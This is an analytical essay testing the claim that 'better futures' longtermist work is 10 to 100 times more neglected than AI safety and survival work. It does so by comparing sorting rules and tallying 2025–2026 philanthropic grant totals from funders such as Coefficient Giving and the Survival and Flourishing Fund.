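# How neglected is research on better futures compared with AI safety?

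## The claim that better futures are more neglected than survival

Longtermism is the view that we should give heavy weight to how our actions affect the very distant future. A longtermist can try to prevent catastrophes that would cut humanity's future short, such as an engineered pandemic or a takeover by AI systems with worthless goals. Or they can assume that humanity survives this century and work on making the centuries after it better. The philosopher William MacAskill calls this second aim "better futures". He and two co-authors argue for it in a series of essays that the research organisation Forethought published in August 2025.

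Part of the case for better-futures work is that it receives fewer resources. Longtermists have put most of their money and labour into preventing catastrophe, much of it into AI safety, which is technical or political work to prevent advanced AI from causing catastrophe. If better-futures work receives far less, some of its best projects may still be unfunded, and one more dollar or researcher might do more good there than in AI safety. Whether that follows depends on which work counts as better-futures work and which counts as AI safety.

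### Surviving and Flourishing

*Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) divides the task of improving the future into Surviving and Flourishing. Surviving means avoiding any event this century that locks the future into near-zero value, and it is measured as a probability, such as an 80% chance of getting through the century. Flourishing is how good the future turns out to be if no such event happens, and it is measured as a percentage of the value of the best feasible future, such as 10%.

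Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* explicitly counts a valueless AI takeover as a failure to Survive, even if humans do not go extinct. For example, a company might train an AI system that is far more capable than any human and pursues something pointless, such as making as many paperclips as possible. The system might then take control before anyone can switch it off. Everybody might die, or a few million people might live on in a corner of the planet that the system has no use for. Either way, the rest of the reachable universe would be used to make paperclips.

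Now suppose that people keep control. They end disease and poverty, settle other star systems and build enormous numbers of digital minds, meaning AI systems that might have experiences or interests that matter morally. Early on, legislators class these minds as property because that suits the owners, and law and commerce come to depend on the rule so heavily that nobody can later undo it. This is a case of lock-in, a state of affairs that is very hard to change for a very long time. If the digital minds do suffer, humanity has Survived but Flourishing is low, because a civilisation that looks splendid to its citizens contains a great deal of misery they never notice.

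People living in a future worth only a small fraction of the best feasible one might not see it as a failure. Forethought suggests that medieval peasants would have taken today's rich countries for Cockaigne, their imagined land where food never runs out. Today's idea of utopia might fall just as far short of what is possible. Fin Moorhouse, who co-wrote two of the essays, cautioned in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* that a future worth a tiny fraction of the best feasible one could still be wildly better than the present, and that all the joy in it would be real.

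The line between Surviving and Flourishing is a matter of definition, and it gives some odd results. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), which MacAskill wrote with the economist Philip Trammell, defines the best feasible future as the 99.99th percentile of what you think might happen, so you would give anything better only one chance in 10,000. A future is "near zero" if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. A takeover by AIs that go on to build a future worth 1% of the best feasible one would therefore count as Surviving, with very low Flourishing. Human coups can also fall in either category, depending on what the new rulers do. MacAskill and Trammell concede in a footnote that this is unintuitive, and say they could not find a better division. The same footnote places s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale) under Flourishing.

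Survival work (research, policy and field-building aimed at raising the chance of Surviving) differs from AI safety. It also includes work on pandemics, and some AI safety projects may do more for Flourishing than for Surviving, for instance by making it more likely that an AI that takes over builds something of value.

### The two quantities multiplied

In the model behind the essays, the value of the future is roughly the product of the two:

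value of the future ≈ Surviving × Flourishing

In MacAskill's illustration, Surviving is 80% and Flourishing is 10%. Eliminating the risk of not Surviving would add 20 percentage points to the chance of a future worth 10% of the best feasible one, a gain of 2% of the best feasible future's value. Raising Flourishing to 100% would gain 72%, or 36 times as much. On these numbers, raising Flourishing from 10% to just 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk of not Surviving.

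The ratio of 36 depends on the assumed values of 80% for Surviving and 10% for Flourishing. If Flourishing stays at 10%, the ratio falls to 9 when Surviving is 50% and to a little over 2 when it is 20%. If Surviving is below 10%, survival becomes the bigger problem. Forethought warns that the argument does not hold for readers who think doom is very likely. In support of the more common view that humanity will probably Survive, it cites an extinction risk of about 4% from the forecasting site Metaculus, 1% from a survey of superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction), and the philosopher Toby Ord's 16% for all existential risk this century. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post, *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival*, objected that Ord's number dates from 2020 and the survey from 2022. The model also assumes that Flourishing is above zero. If the future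 were bad on balance, making survival more likely would do harm.

### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

MacAskill and Trammell use a framework to get from the size of a problem to a decision about money or careers. The framework is standard among effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. The funder now called Coefficient Giving created it. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, sets out the fuller version.

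Scale is how much better things would be if somebody solved the problem. Neglectedness is how few resources the problem gets. Tractability, which 80,000 Hours calls solvability, is the share of the problem that a given percentage increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness accounts for the absolute size of that increase, since doubling a field of ten people takes ten more people, while doubling a field of ten thousand takes ten thousand more. In the formal version, the three are multiplied to give the good that one more dollar does.

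Neglect counts in a problem's favour because people tend to take the best opportunities first. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* estimates that progress gets harder roughly in proportion to the resources a problem already receives. If two problems are similar in scale and one gets ten times the resources, an extra person will find it about ten times harder to make progress there. Differences in resources can be very large. The framework article compares about $300 billion a year for global health with under $100 million for efforts against factory farming.

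Neglect makes a problem more promising only when people have bad reasons for not working on it. 80,000 Hours gives ageing as a doubtful case. Ageing accounts for almost two thirds of the world's ill health, and very few institutes work on its causes, but one reason is that many scientists believe the problem is very hard. 80,000 Hours also warns that narrowly defined problems tend to look more pressing than broad ones (malaria will look more pressing than "global health"), and that combining the scale of one problem with the neglectedness of another produces nonsense. The last warning applies directly to better futures, because the 36-fold figure covers everything that might make a surviving future fall short of the best. Any count of resources has to cover all of that too, not just the two or three topics where almost nobody works.

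### The 10 to 100 times estimate

MacAskill and Trammell expect Flourishing to be "something like 10x–100x more neglected than Survival", in terms of money and labour adjusted for quality. They call this "just a rough guesstimate".

If, for illustration, survival work received the equivalent of $1 billion of well-aimed effort a year, the estimate would put better-futures work between $10 million and $100 million.

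Quality-adjusted resources are money and labour weighted by how well they are aimed at the problem. Without the weighting, the claim would be hard to defend, since much of what governments, universities and charities do could be counted as trying to make the future better. With it, most of that activity can count for very little. Forethought gives autocracy as an example. Many people work against it, but very few work on preventing military coups that use AI, which the paper considers plausibly the most effective thing to work on at present. That may well be right, but the answer depends largely on the weights, and MacAskill and Trammell publish neither weights nor any tally of budgets and staff. Their range is a judgement by two well-informed people who both favour more work on Flourishing.

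The claim also covers two populations, society at large and the much smaller group of people who already take longtermism seriously. For society at large, the argument is that people want to avoid dying much more than they want to perfect the distant future. Among longtermists, according to the paper, AI safety and pandemic prevention have gained a lot of attention and investment in the last few years, while work on the quality of the future has gained less. The gap may not be the same size in both groups. MacAskill also argues that failures of Flourishing are subtle, which could explain the neglect in either group. A future can be wonderful by present standards and still miss most of what was possible, so the failure doesn't alarm people.

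The EA Forum, the main discussion site for effective altruists, reposted the whole series in April 2026, as announced in *Better Futures Highlight Week* (Tremlett, 2026). The range is the same in the reposted text, but that isn't evidence that anyone had checked it in the meantime.

Even an exact figure would only compare allocations, not show which problem matters more or where the next dollar should go. 80,000 Hours jokingly uses a campaign to bring back Crystal Pepsi, a discontinued soft drink, to show that neglect alone doesn't make a cause a priority. MacAskill and Trammell do not treat their estimate as decisive either. They estimate that work on Flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable than work on Surviving, call this the least certain of their three parameters, and conclude that the differences in neglectedness and tractability roughly cancel out.

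On their own account, lower tractability takes away about as much as neglectedness adds, so their argument for better futures depends on scale rather than on the 10 to 100 times figure for neglectedness. Their table of possible values for Surviving and Flourishing gives ratios from 1.9 to 9,801, and they settle on something of the order of 100 in favour of Flourishing. Taken literally, their central figures make work on Flourishing about 100 times as valuable as work on survival. Yet they claim only that it is "at least in the same ballpark", and MacAskill names doubt about tractability as the reason he is not confident of more. This restraint seems wise, given how uncertain the inputs are.

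### Three replies, and what a test would require

One reply is that survival work is also neglected, and is more urgent because nobody can improve a future that has been lost. Forethought agrees that existential risk is extremely neglected, so the estimate may be a ratio between two small numbers. *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* adds that longtermists have already shifted a good deal of their attention to dangers that would not kill everyone, such as extreme concentration of power, and that they have a clear reason to focus on extinction.

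Another reply is that the gap depends on how you classify the work. The EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025) asked whether, on the margin, reducing the chance of extinction is better than increasing the value of futures where we survive. Several participants in the *Discussion thread existential choices debate week* rejected the dichotomy, and one held that reducing existential risk from AI is almost entirely a matter of improving futures in which "we" survive, even if all the humans die. If AI safety counts as work on better futures, the gap could close or even reverse.

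The remaining reply is that few people work on better futures because the work is hard to do well. Maxime Riche quotes a version from the same debate, which holds that improving the value of the future is much less tractable than reducing existential risk because long-run trajectories are complex, empirical evidence is lacking and robust interventions are difficult to identify. *Against neglectedness*, a broader critique of the framework, argues that neglectedness is much weaker evidence about a cause than even a shallow look at the cause.

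Settling any of this takes several steps, and the order matters, because each step needs the result of the one before.

1. Decide which organisations and projects count as survival work, which count as better-futures work, and what to do with those that serve both.
2. Count the money and the people on each side by the same rule and for the same period, then discount whatever is poorly aimed.
3. Adjust for institutes and funds that have closed or changed course, since an old list of organisations can make a field look larger than it is.
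4. Estimate whether the gap will last long enough for a new donor or researcher to make use of it.
5. Work out what one more dollar or researcher would achieve on each side, given the tractability of the work and how quickly returns diminish.

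## Deciding which work counts on each side

In one funder's 2025 grants, the ratio of survival work to better-futures work can be about 100 to 1 or about 3 to 1, depending on how you sort the grants. Anyone testing the 10 to 100 times estimate therefore has to choose a sorting rule before counting budgets or staff.

To sort research between the two sides, you have to decide which futures count as failures to Survive, and then where to put a project that could change several futures at once. MacAskill and Trammell answer the first question precisely but give no rule for the second.

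### Where Surviving stops

The cut-off for a failure to Survive is 0.1 percentage points from zero. The margin is needed because, as Forethought points out, a cut-off at exactly zero would arguably make almost all current longtermist work count as work on Flourishing. A future run by misaligned AI is very unlikely to be worth exactly nothing, so alignment research would count as work on better futures, which would then look well funded.

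The margin puts a paperclip-style takeover on the survival side, but other cases could fall on either side. Suppose a general uses AI systems to seize a powerful state, and his regime eventually controls everything humanity could ever reach. If he fills it with monuments to himself, the future might be worth 0.05% of the best feasible one, and humanity has not Survived. The future might instead be worth 5% if he lets his subjects multiply and live fairly well, in which case humanity has Survived with low Flourishing. A project that trains military AI systems to refuse illegal orders could block the coup in either case, so classifying the project by this rule would require forecasting what the general would do with his power.

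MacAskill and Trammell concede that AI takeovers divide in the same way. S-risks fall under Flourishing because the value of a future full of suffering is very negative, not near zero. A group that exists to prevent such suffering therefore does better-futures work, even if its donors think of it as an AI safety group.

The width of the margin matters too. If you widened it to 2 percentage points, a takeover by AIs that build a future worth 1% would become a failure to Survive, and work to prevent it would count on the other side. Forethought defends 0.1 as a natural way to make precise what people already mean by existential catastrophe. That seems right for a future in which AIs fill the universe with paperclips, but less obviously right for one ruled by a dictator.

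MacAskill and Trammell considered dividing futures by whether humans control them, but rejected this because the line between human and non-human control is very blurry, and because a future after humans lose control needn't be worthless. They think some people should try to improve such futures, for instance by making it more likely that a misaligned AI produces something of value even if it kills us all. Forethought gives this as an example of work on Flourishing. Yet if the work lifts a takeover future from nothing to 5%, it turns a failure to Survive into a case of Surviving, so by the 0.1-point rule it raises Surviving.

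Even preventing human extinction doesn't belong entirely on the survival side. A pandemic might kill every human but leave other species intact, and Forethought thinks it more likely than not that nonhuman life would then develop a civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years before the Earth becomes uninhabitable. Since the model measures the difference that Earth-originating intelligent life makes, such a pandemic might not lock in a future of near-zero value. Part of the case for preventing it would then be that a human civilisation might do better than its successor, which is a question about Flourishing.

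Another problem arises if aliens would otherwise have settled our part of the universe and used it well. An AI that covers it with worthless structures then does great harm by displacing them, so its effect is far below zero and the takeover would count as Surviving. MacAskill and Trammell change the baseline to prevent this, saying they don't want to make the case for Flourishing by reclassifying attempts to prevent AI takeover. This is fair-minded, but it means they first decided where takeover work belongs and then fitted the definition to that decision.

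### Three counts and seven hard cases

A narrow count sorts work by the organisation's stated aim, so everything done by a group that exists to prevent catastrophe counts as survival work. A topic count sorts each project by subject, whoever runs it. A wide count sorts work by likely effect and can divide one project between the two sides, as long as the shares add up to the whole.

The three counts agree about a laboratory that screens DNA orders for dangerous viruses. They disagree about several subjects that come up whenever people discuss better futures:

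- AI-enabled coups, in which a small group uses AI to take over a state.
- Gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence bit by bit as AI systems take over economic and political roles.
- The choice of values for AI systems, as distinct from the technical problem of making a system follow any values at all.
- AI welfare, which concerns the interests of digital minds.
- Cooperation between AI systems, so that powerful systems with different owners or goals don't threaten or fight each other.
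- AI for public reasoning, meaning tools that help people find out what is true and make decisions together.
- Space governance, or who may own and use resources beyond the Earth.

| Work | Narrow count: the organisation's aim | Topic count: the project's subject | Wide count: the likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled coups | Survival at an AI safety group, better futures at Forethought | Better futures | Split, according to what the new rulers would build |
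| Gradual disempowerment | Survival at an AI safety group | Disputed, since loss of control is also an AI safety subject | Split, according to what the world would be worth afterwards |
| Choice of values for AI | Survival at an AI safety group, neither at an AI company | Better futures | Split, since good values help whether or not people keep control |
| AI welfare | Better futures at a group devoted to digital minds | Better futures | Nearly all better futures |
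| Cooperation between AI systems | Better futures at an s-risk group, survival at most others | Disputed | Split, since conflict could destroy value or cause suffering |
| AI for public reasoning | Usually neither | Better futures | Split, since clearer thinking helps with both |
| Space governance | Usually neither | Better futures | Nearly all better futures |

Gradual disempowerment is hard to classify because it involves no single moment of takeover. The definition of Surviving still applies, because it refers to a lock-in by 2100, and a gradual loss of control can lead to lock-in just as a coup can. Research on gradual disempowerment counts as safety work if the result would be a worthless world that nobody can change, since people would then have failed to Survive, but as better-futures work if the result would be a mediocre world, since they would have Survived.

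Funders often put better futures subjects, such as AI welfare, under AI safety. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) includes the Swiss foundation Macroscopic, whose AI safety priorities are preventing misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between advanced AI systems. If you took your AI safety total from the bulletin and also counted AI welfare grants as better futures funding, you would count some money twice.

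Research on which values to give AI also falls on both sides. Forethought wants a set of values that would lead a superintelligent AI to produce a good future even if it disempowers humanity, and that would steer people away from a catastrophic lock-in if alignment succeeds. Shapira (2026), in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*, describes the priorities of the donor Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn lists "protective moralities" that might lead an uncontrollable AI to treat us well under AI extinction risk. A researcher could probably send much the same proposal to a better-futures fund and to a fund for reducing extinction risk.

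### One funder's grants under each count

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists about $34 million of grants from Jaan Tallinn. The fund's name covers both sides, so its grants are a good test of how to sort work between AI safety and better futures.

People usually describe such a portfolio by cause area. You can assign each grantee one or two areas based on the last two years of work shown on its website, since several grantees had recently moved into AI. The minimum for each area is the money that went to organisations working mainly there. The maximum adds the full grant of every organisation that does some work there, and the midpoint is the estimate. For AI this gives between $28.2 million and $30.6 million, with a midpoint of $29.4 million, or 86% of the round. Biosecurity comes to about $2.6 million, or 7%, and other global catastrophic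 risks to less than $0.2 million. The rest went to causes such as fertility, longevity and forecasting.

The minimum biosecurity figure of $2,254,000 is exactly what the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for SecureBio and SecureDNA. The maximum is $625,000 higher, which matches the grants to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and Panoplia Laboratories. Taking the midpoint means assuming that half the money for mixed organisations went to biosecurity. This assumption is crude, but it can't change the overall result much.

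However, a breakdown by cause doesn't settle the question about better futures, because all seven hard cases except space governance would fall under AI. The 86% could be all survival work or mostly better-futures work. We can find out by taking the roughly $32 million for AI, biosecurity and other catastrophes as the pool and moving grants out of it under each count.

On a narrow count, two organisations clearly do better-futures work. Forethought got $103,000, and the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on s-risks, got $200,000. Together they received less than 1% of the round, and the survival side received about 105 times as much. The better-futures total is so small that also counting the $60,000 for the Macrostrategy Research Initiative would lower that ratio to below 90.

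Counting by topic adds groups that work on one of the hard cases, whatever their stated aim. Reasonable candidates are the AI & Democracy Foundation, the Meaning Alignment Institute, Compassion in Machine Learning, EthicsNet's Creed.Space, Modeling Cooperation and the Plurality Institute, which received $673,000 in total. Including them lowers the ratio to about 32 to 1. A broader definition of public reasoning would also include the forecasting site Metaculus ($750,000) and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism ($783,000), lowering the ratio to about 12 to 1.

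The wide count requires a guess about the effects of policy and governance work. Seven grantees have policy or governance in their names, including the AI Policy Institute, the Centre for the Governance of AI and RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, and they received $5.4 million. If half of what they achieve improves futures in which humanity survives, the ratio is about 5 to 1, and if all of it does, the ratio is about 3 to 1.

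| Sorting rule | Better-futures side | Survival side compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | $0.3 million | 105 times as large |
| Topic, strict | $1.0 million | 32 times |
| Topic, loose | $2.5 million | 12 times |
| Wide, half of policy grants | $5.2 million | 5 times |
| Wide, all policy grants | $7.9 million | 3 times |

Both versions of the topic count fall within MacAskill and Trammell's range of 10 to 100, while the narrow count falls just above it and the wide count below it. This is weak support for their estimate, because the counts cover one donor in one year and don't adjust for quality, and another reader could reasonably classify several of these grants differently.

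The topic count is probably the most useful of the three for a donor. A narrow count misses work on better futures inside organisations with other aims, and a wide count depends on guesses that nobody can check. But funders' lists aren't enough for a proper topic count, which would need the grantees' own budgets. The Survival and Flourishing Fund describes every grant in the round as general support for an organisation, programme or researcher, so the grantee decides which projects to spend it on.

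### Why the names of the tracks don't help

The Survival and Flourishing Fund divides its main round into tracks, which seem at first to offer a shortcut for sorting its grants. According to the fund, the 2026 Freedom Track was for avoiding concentrations of authority and for uses of AI that strengthen freedom, while the Fairness Track was for using AI to empower the disempowered. Shapira, a recommender (grant evaluator) on the Main Track, says that Freedom includes free speech, privacy and the sovereignty of self-governing territories, and that Fairness includes resisting monopolies in AI. All of these goals could go unmet even if humanity survives.

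The fund planned $2 million to $4 million for each of the two specialised tracks and $10 million to $20 million for the Main Track, but Manifund puts the round at $63.13 million. The Freedom Track accounts for $31.22 million of that, the Main Track for $13.49 million and the Fairness Track for $8.02 million. The remaining $10.40 million comes from a "synthetic mean recommender", which averages all the evaluators' preferences.

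Survival and Flourishing Fund's tracks are a poor way to sort its grants into better futures and survival, because each track is a panel of evaluators that can recommend money for any eligible application in the round. It would be a mistake to count Freedom and Fairness as better futures and Main as survival, which would make better futures look almost three times as well funded. In 2025, the fund reported that recommenders had crossed the boundaries so much that the distinctions between tracks meant less. That year the Freedom panel recommended $1.56 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest groups warning that AI could cause human extinction. It recommended $6,000 for Forethought and nothing for the AI & Democracy Foundation.

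The labels applicants chose are not much better. Applications aimed at freedom alone received $1.11 million in 2025, and those aimed at both freedom and fairness received $10.71 million. Applicants may have chosen both labels just to get the attention of more evaluators.

So the $31.22 million from the Freedom Track in 2026 doesn't measure spending on freedom. On a narrow count, most of the round would still be survival work, since Manifund reports that most of the fund's grants go to reducing existential risk from AI. On a topic count, each of the 115 grants would be classified by subject, whatever its track, so a study of how to prevent AI-enabled coups would count as better futures even if the Main panel had funded it. On a wide count, much of what all three panels supported would partly count as better futures, because a law that stops a company from building a dangerous system may also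 limit that company's power.

The grant evaluators may group both kinds of work together. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 428*, by a blogger who helped evaluate the 2026 grants, describes recent rounds as being about "making AI go well" and lists technical safety, policy, freedom and fairness under that heading.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's three separate rounds for animal welfare, climate change and human self-enhancement, at $2 million to $4 million each, are also hard to classify. The fund justifies the animal welfare round partly by arguing that how humanity treats animals today may shape how AI systems later treat all sentient life. If we accept that reasoning, a wide count could include grants to improve conditions on farms.

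### If AI governance already improves the future

A sceptic can use the wide count to argue that better-futures work isn't neglected. AI governance often aims to keep power dispersed, make companies accountable and preserve people's ability to correct mistakes, all of which would make the future better if humanity survives. On this view, better-futures work already has a large budget, and the gap appears only because the work is classified under another name.

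If all seven policy grants from 2025 are counted as better-futures work, survival work still received three times as much money. Closing the gap would also require moving about a third of the remaining survival funding, which includes technical safety research and biosecurity. Someone who thinks alignment mainly determines how good the future is, not whether there is one, could consistently do that. But they would also have to reject MacAskill and Trammell's line between Surviving and Flourishing, which is meant to keep most takeover prevention under Surviving.

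A wide count should also apply the same standard to both sides. If AI governance counts partly as better-futures work because it disperses power, then work on public reasoning should count partly as survival work, because a better-informed public may regulate dangerous AI sooner.

AI safety work that improves the future as a side effect makes research on better futures less neglected only where it uses up the same opportunities. Somebody who lobbies for safety tests on new AI models may make the future fairer, but they haven't worked out what legal status digital minds should have, so a donor can still fund that project. Side effects do make the problem smaller, so they belong in an estimate of its scale.

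The objection is therefore strong for AI-enabled coups and gradual disempowerment, where people in AI governance may already be doing the projects a better-futures donor would want. It is weak for AI welfare and space governance. A donor choosing between projects needs to know about this difference, which a single ratio for all of Flourishing doesn't show.

### If governments already improve the future

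The opposite objection counts work done outside longtermism. Governments and charities spend vast sums on schools, courts, elections and welfare, all of which are meant to improve society, and some of the benefits may last. If this spending counts, Flourishing is not neglected at all, and preventing an AI takeover is a tiny field by comparison.

Whether ordinary spending closes the gap depends on how much weight you give it. Suppose, for illustration, that society spends $1 trillion a year on it and $1 billion on well-aimed survival work. If one dollar in ten thousand of the ordinary spending does as much for the long-run future as a dollar of dedicated better-futures work, it adds $100 million, which is already the most that the estimate of a 10- to 100-fold gap allows. If the figure is one dollar in a thousand, the gap disappears. Nobody knows the weight to within a factor of ten. For consistency,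 you would also have to count some government spending on public health, defence and arms control as survival work.

Forethought answers that a crowded area can contain neglected sub-problems. AI-enabled coups, for example, are neglected within the fight against autocracy. The general point is sound. Even with twice the budget, a foundation that monitors elections couldn't stop a leader who lost from using an army of obedient drones to stay in power. Similarly, education ministries don't work on how to distribute star systems.

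But the reply shows only that some parts of Flourishing are neglected, while the 36-fold advantage in scale applies to Flourishing as a whole. If the reason to fund work on AI-enabled coups is that few people do it, the relevant scale is the value lost to such coups, which is only a fraction of the total.

AI safety has neglected areas too. A large field may put most of its effort into a few popular research programmes and leave other problems to a handful of people. Comparing the most neglected part of better futures with the whole of AI safety is therefore bound to favour better futures. It would be fairer to compare preventing AI-enabled coups with an equally obscure problem in AI safety, and estimate the scale of each separately. The ratio might still favour better futures, but it could be much smaller than 10.

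## Counting the money and people in AI safety and extinction risk

Philanthropists committed at least $600 million to work on AI safety and extinction risk in 2025, and will probably commit between $1.7 billion and $2 billion in 2026. Most of this money is for AI safety, and more than half of it comes from one funder, Coefficient Giving. About 1,100 people worked on AI safety in 2025, according to the latest headcount.

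If MacAskill and Trammell are right about a gap of 10 to 100 times, better-futures work should have received roughly $6 million to $60 million in 2025 and employed 11 to 110 people, before any adjustment for quality. But several of the inputs for AI safety and extinction risk are guesses, and a few could be off by $100 million.

### The funders Manifund lists

The best starting point is Manifund's bulletin of AI safety funders, last updated on 1 November 2026. For funders that also support other causes, Manifund tries to count only their AI safety money and staff.

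| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Grantmaking staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M | 75 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | 3 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | 18 |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | 11 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M | 12 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | 10 |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | 2 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15M | $40M | 1 |
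| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | 2 |
| Four smaller funders | $7M | $33M | 6 |
| Total | $566M | $1,852M | 140 |

Some of these are foundations spending their own money, such as the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in the company OpenAI. Others mostly direct other people's money. Longview advises rich donors, Astralis pools gifts from well over a dozen of them, and Lightcone Commons runs grant rounds in which several funders share evaluators.

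The totals in the last row are simple sums of Manifund's figures, and they need correcting before anyone compares them with better-futures work.

### Coefficient Giving's totals

Coefficient accounts for 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of the 2026 total, so an error in its row matters more than an error in any other row. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, through their foundation Good Ventures.

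There are at least three totals for Coefficient Giving's AI giving in 2025: $324 million, $351 million and $409 million. The $324 million is the sum of 189 grants on the public list of its Navigating Transformative AI Fund. Manifund reaches $409 million by adding $85 million from a second fund, which is for global catastrophic risks generally, so some of that money may have nothing to do with AI. The $351 million comes from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) and covers commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (work that brings people and organisations into a field).

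The $351 million exceeds the public total for the whole AI fund, which is odd. The public list may be missing some grants, or some of the fieldbuilding money may sit in the second fund. The description of the $351 million also doesn't mention policy work, and if those grants come on top, the true figure is higher. The public lists keep changing as well. In the two weeks before 1 October 2026, the second fund's total for 2025 fell from $97 million to $85 million, apparently because Coefficient had re-dated or reclassified some grants. A fair range for 2025 is therefore $351 million to $409 million.

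Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports $157 million for technical AI safety in 2025, up from $46 million in 2024. Technical AI safety is only one of its AI programmes, so comparing these figures with the $1 billion expected for 2026 would greatly exaggerate the growth. The comparable figures are $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and over $1 billion expected in 2026, roughly a sixfold increase in two years.

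The scope of the $1 billion figure changed during 2026. In the spring, while recruiting grantmakers, Coefficient Giving (2026) expected to allocate about that much across AI safety and catastrophic biological risks together, and it gave the same scope in its job description. In May, Muehlhauser (2026) wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that Good Ventures alone would give about $1 billion to AI, with additional money from other donors whom Coefficient advises. By September, Coefficient Giving was on track to commit over $1 billion to AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, and it listed more than $150 million for biosecurity separately. The September statement is the most recent and the most specific, so the $1 billion can be treated as funding for AI alone, and biosecurity funding can be added to it.

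But even a funder's own forecast can be badly wrong. In March, Coefficient's chief executive warned that its AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, because staff might focus on creating new organisations that could absorb more money later. In August alone, Coefficient committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

The two funds' public grant lists show $287 million for 2026, less than 30% of what Coefficient expects to commit. Manifund points out that the lists omit Coefficient's largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million for a new alignment research organisation called Resolution.

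### Promises, guesses and double counting

Coefficient Giving's totals are commitments, and several of its largest grants cover more than one year. It recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Kairos, which supports student groups and other routes into AI safety, raised $50 million from Coefficient for two years. These grants add up to $188 million in commitments but only about $83 million a year.

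If half of Coefficient's $1 billion is for later years, its grantees would have $500 million less to spend in 2026, although some would still be using earlier grants. BlueDot Impact, for example, a training organisation that also makes grants, is in the middle of a three-year grant of $25.6 million from 2025. Commitments are fine for comparing two fields if you count multi-year grants the same way in both, but they are a poor guide to how much work is going on this year.

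Five other rows for 2026 look too high:

- The OpenAI Foundation had announced more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, which it was still finalising in June. By November it had not published a list. The remaining $120 million is an extrapolation from its broader spending plans.
- Longview's $200 million was a target in hiring materials that it has since taken down. Its AI giving more than doubled in 2025. If it doubled again, it would reach $120 million.
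- Macroscopic plans to give "up to" $100 million across all its focus areas, which include animal welfare. Half of that for AI safety is a reasonable guess.
- Astralis planned to "mobilise" $100 million by the end of 2026 and had reached $60 million by August. But mobilising seems to mean raising money, since Astralis separately set itself the goal of making $100 million in grants in 2027.
- Manifund lists $40 million for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund on the strength of private communications, but its own grants database has $25 million.

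Using the lower figures reduces the 2026 total by $305 million. This is cautious, but Coefficient's sudden growth shows that cautious estimates can be too low. The 2025 total is probably too low as well, because it includes nothing for Astralis, which had already deployed some of its first $30 million.

The grants database, Trace, won't settle these questions. Manifund (2026) compiles it from tax filings, funders' websites and recipients' announcements, uses AI to assign most of the cause labels, and fills in guesses for funders that don't report. By November 2026, it had recorded $3.5 billion of AI safety funding since 2007. Funders expect to give more than half that amount in 2026 alone, so old totals are a poor guide to the field's current size.

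Double counting has little effect on the 2026 total. BlueDot makes grants partly with money from Coefficient, the Tactical Opportunities Fund gives some of its money through Manifund, and the fund formerly known as the Long-Term Future Fund sent most of its remaining cash through Lightcone Commons. Even if all of BlueDot's $11 million came from Coefficient, removing these overlaps would lower the total by only about $17 million. Moskovitz also put $29 million into the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round and planned to put about $5 million into Lightcone's first round. If Coefficient counts those gifts as its own, the overlap rises to about $51 million, which is still under 3% of the total.

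Adding the amounts that recipients announce to the funders' rows could count a lot of money twice. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, an announcement from the research nonprofit FAR.AI (2026), names Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the supporters. Most of that $30 million may already be in the funders' rows.

Pledged money may also never be given. The Navigation Fund, a foundation set up by the entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once announced that it was giving $20 million a year to AI safety. Manifund found that the money seemed not to have materialised and that the plan was no longer on the foundation's website.

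### Biosecurity, nuclear weapons and smaller funders

The count should also include spending on preventing engineered pandemics and nuclear war. The largest addition is Coefficient Giving's biosecurity programme, which gave $30 million in 2024, $65 million in 2025, and more than $150 million in 2026 by the time Coefficient published these figures in September. The programme concentrates on worst-case pandemics, for example by supporting better respirators and systems that can detect unfamiliar pathogens. It therefore fits this count better than ordinary public health spending, which mostly deals with diseases that could never end civilisation.

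Nuclear risk gets much less money from the funders in this comparison. In 2025, Longview Philanthropy helped launch a $10 million consortium to revive philanthropy on nuclear weapons. Longview directed more than $75 million in total that year, about $15 million more than the figure in its AI row, and its other programmes include a nuclear weapons policy fund. A little of Longview's money went to research on digital minds, which counts as better-futures research.

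Founders Pledge, which helps entrepreneurs give to charity, received $10.8 million for its programme on catastrophic risks in 2025. It used some of the money to support unofficial diplomacy between rival states. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, made eight grants worth $7.1 million. Neither organisation appears in Manifund's main table.

| Source of money | 2025 | 2026 |
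|---|---|---|
| Manifund's main table, corrected | $506M to $564M | $1,530M to $1,835M |
| Coefficient's biosecurity grants | $65M | $150M so far |
| Longview's other giving | $15M | not estimated |
| Founders Pledge and the Future of Life Institute | $18M | $18M if unchanged |
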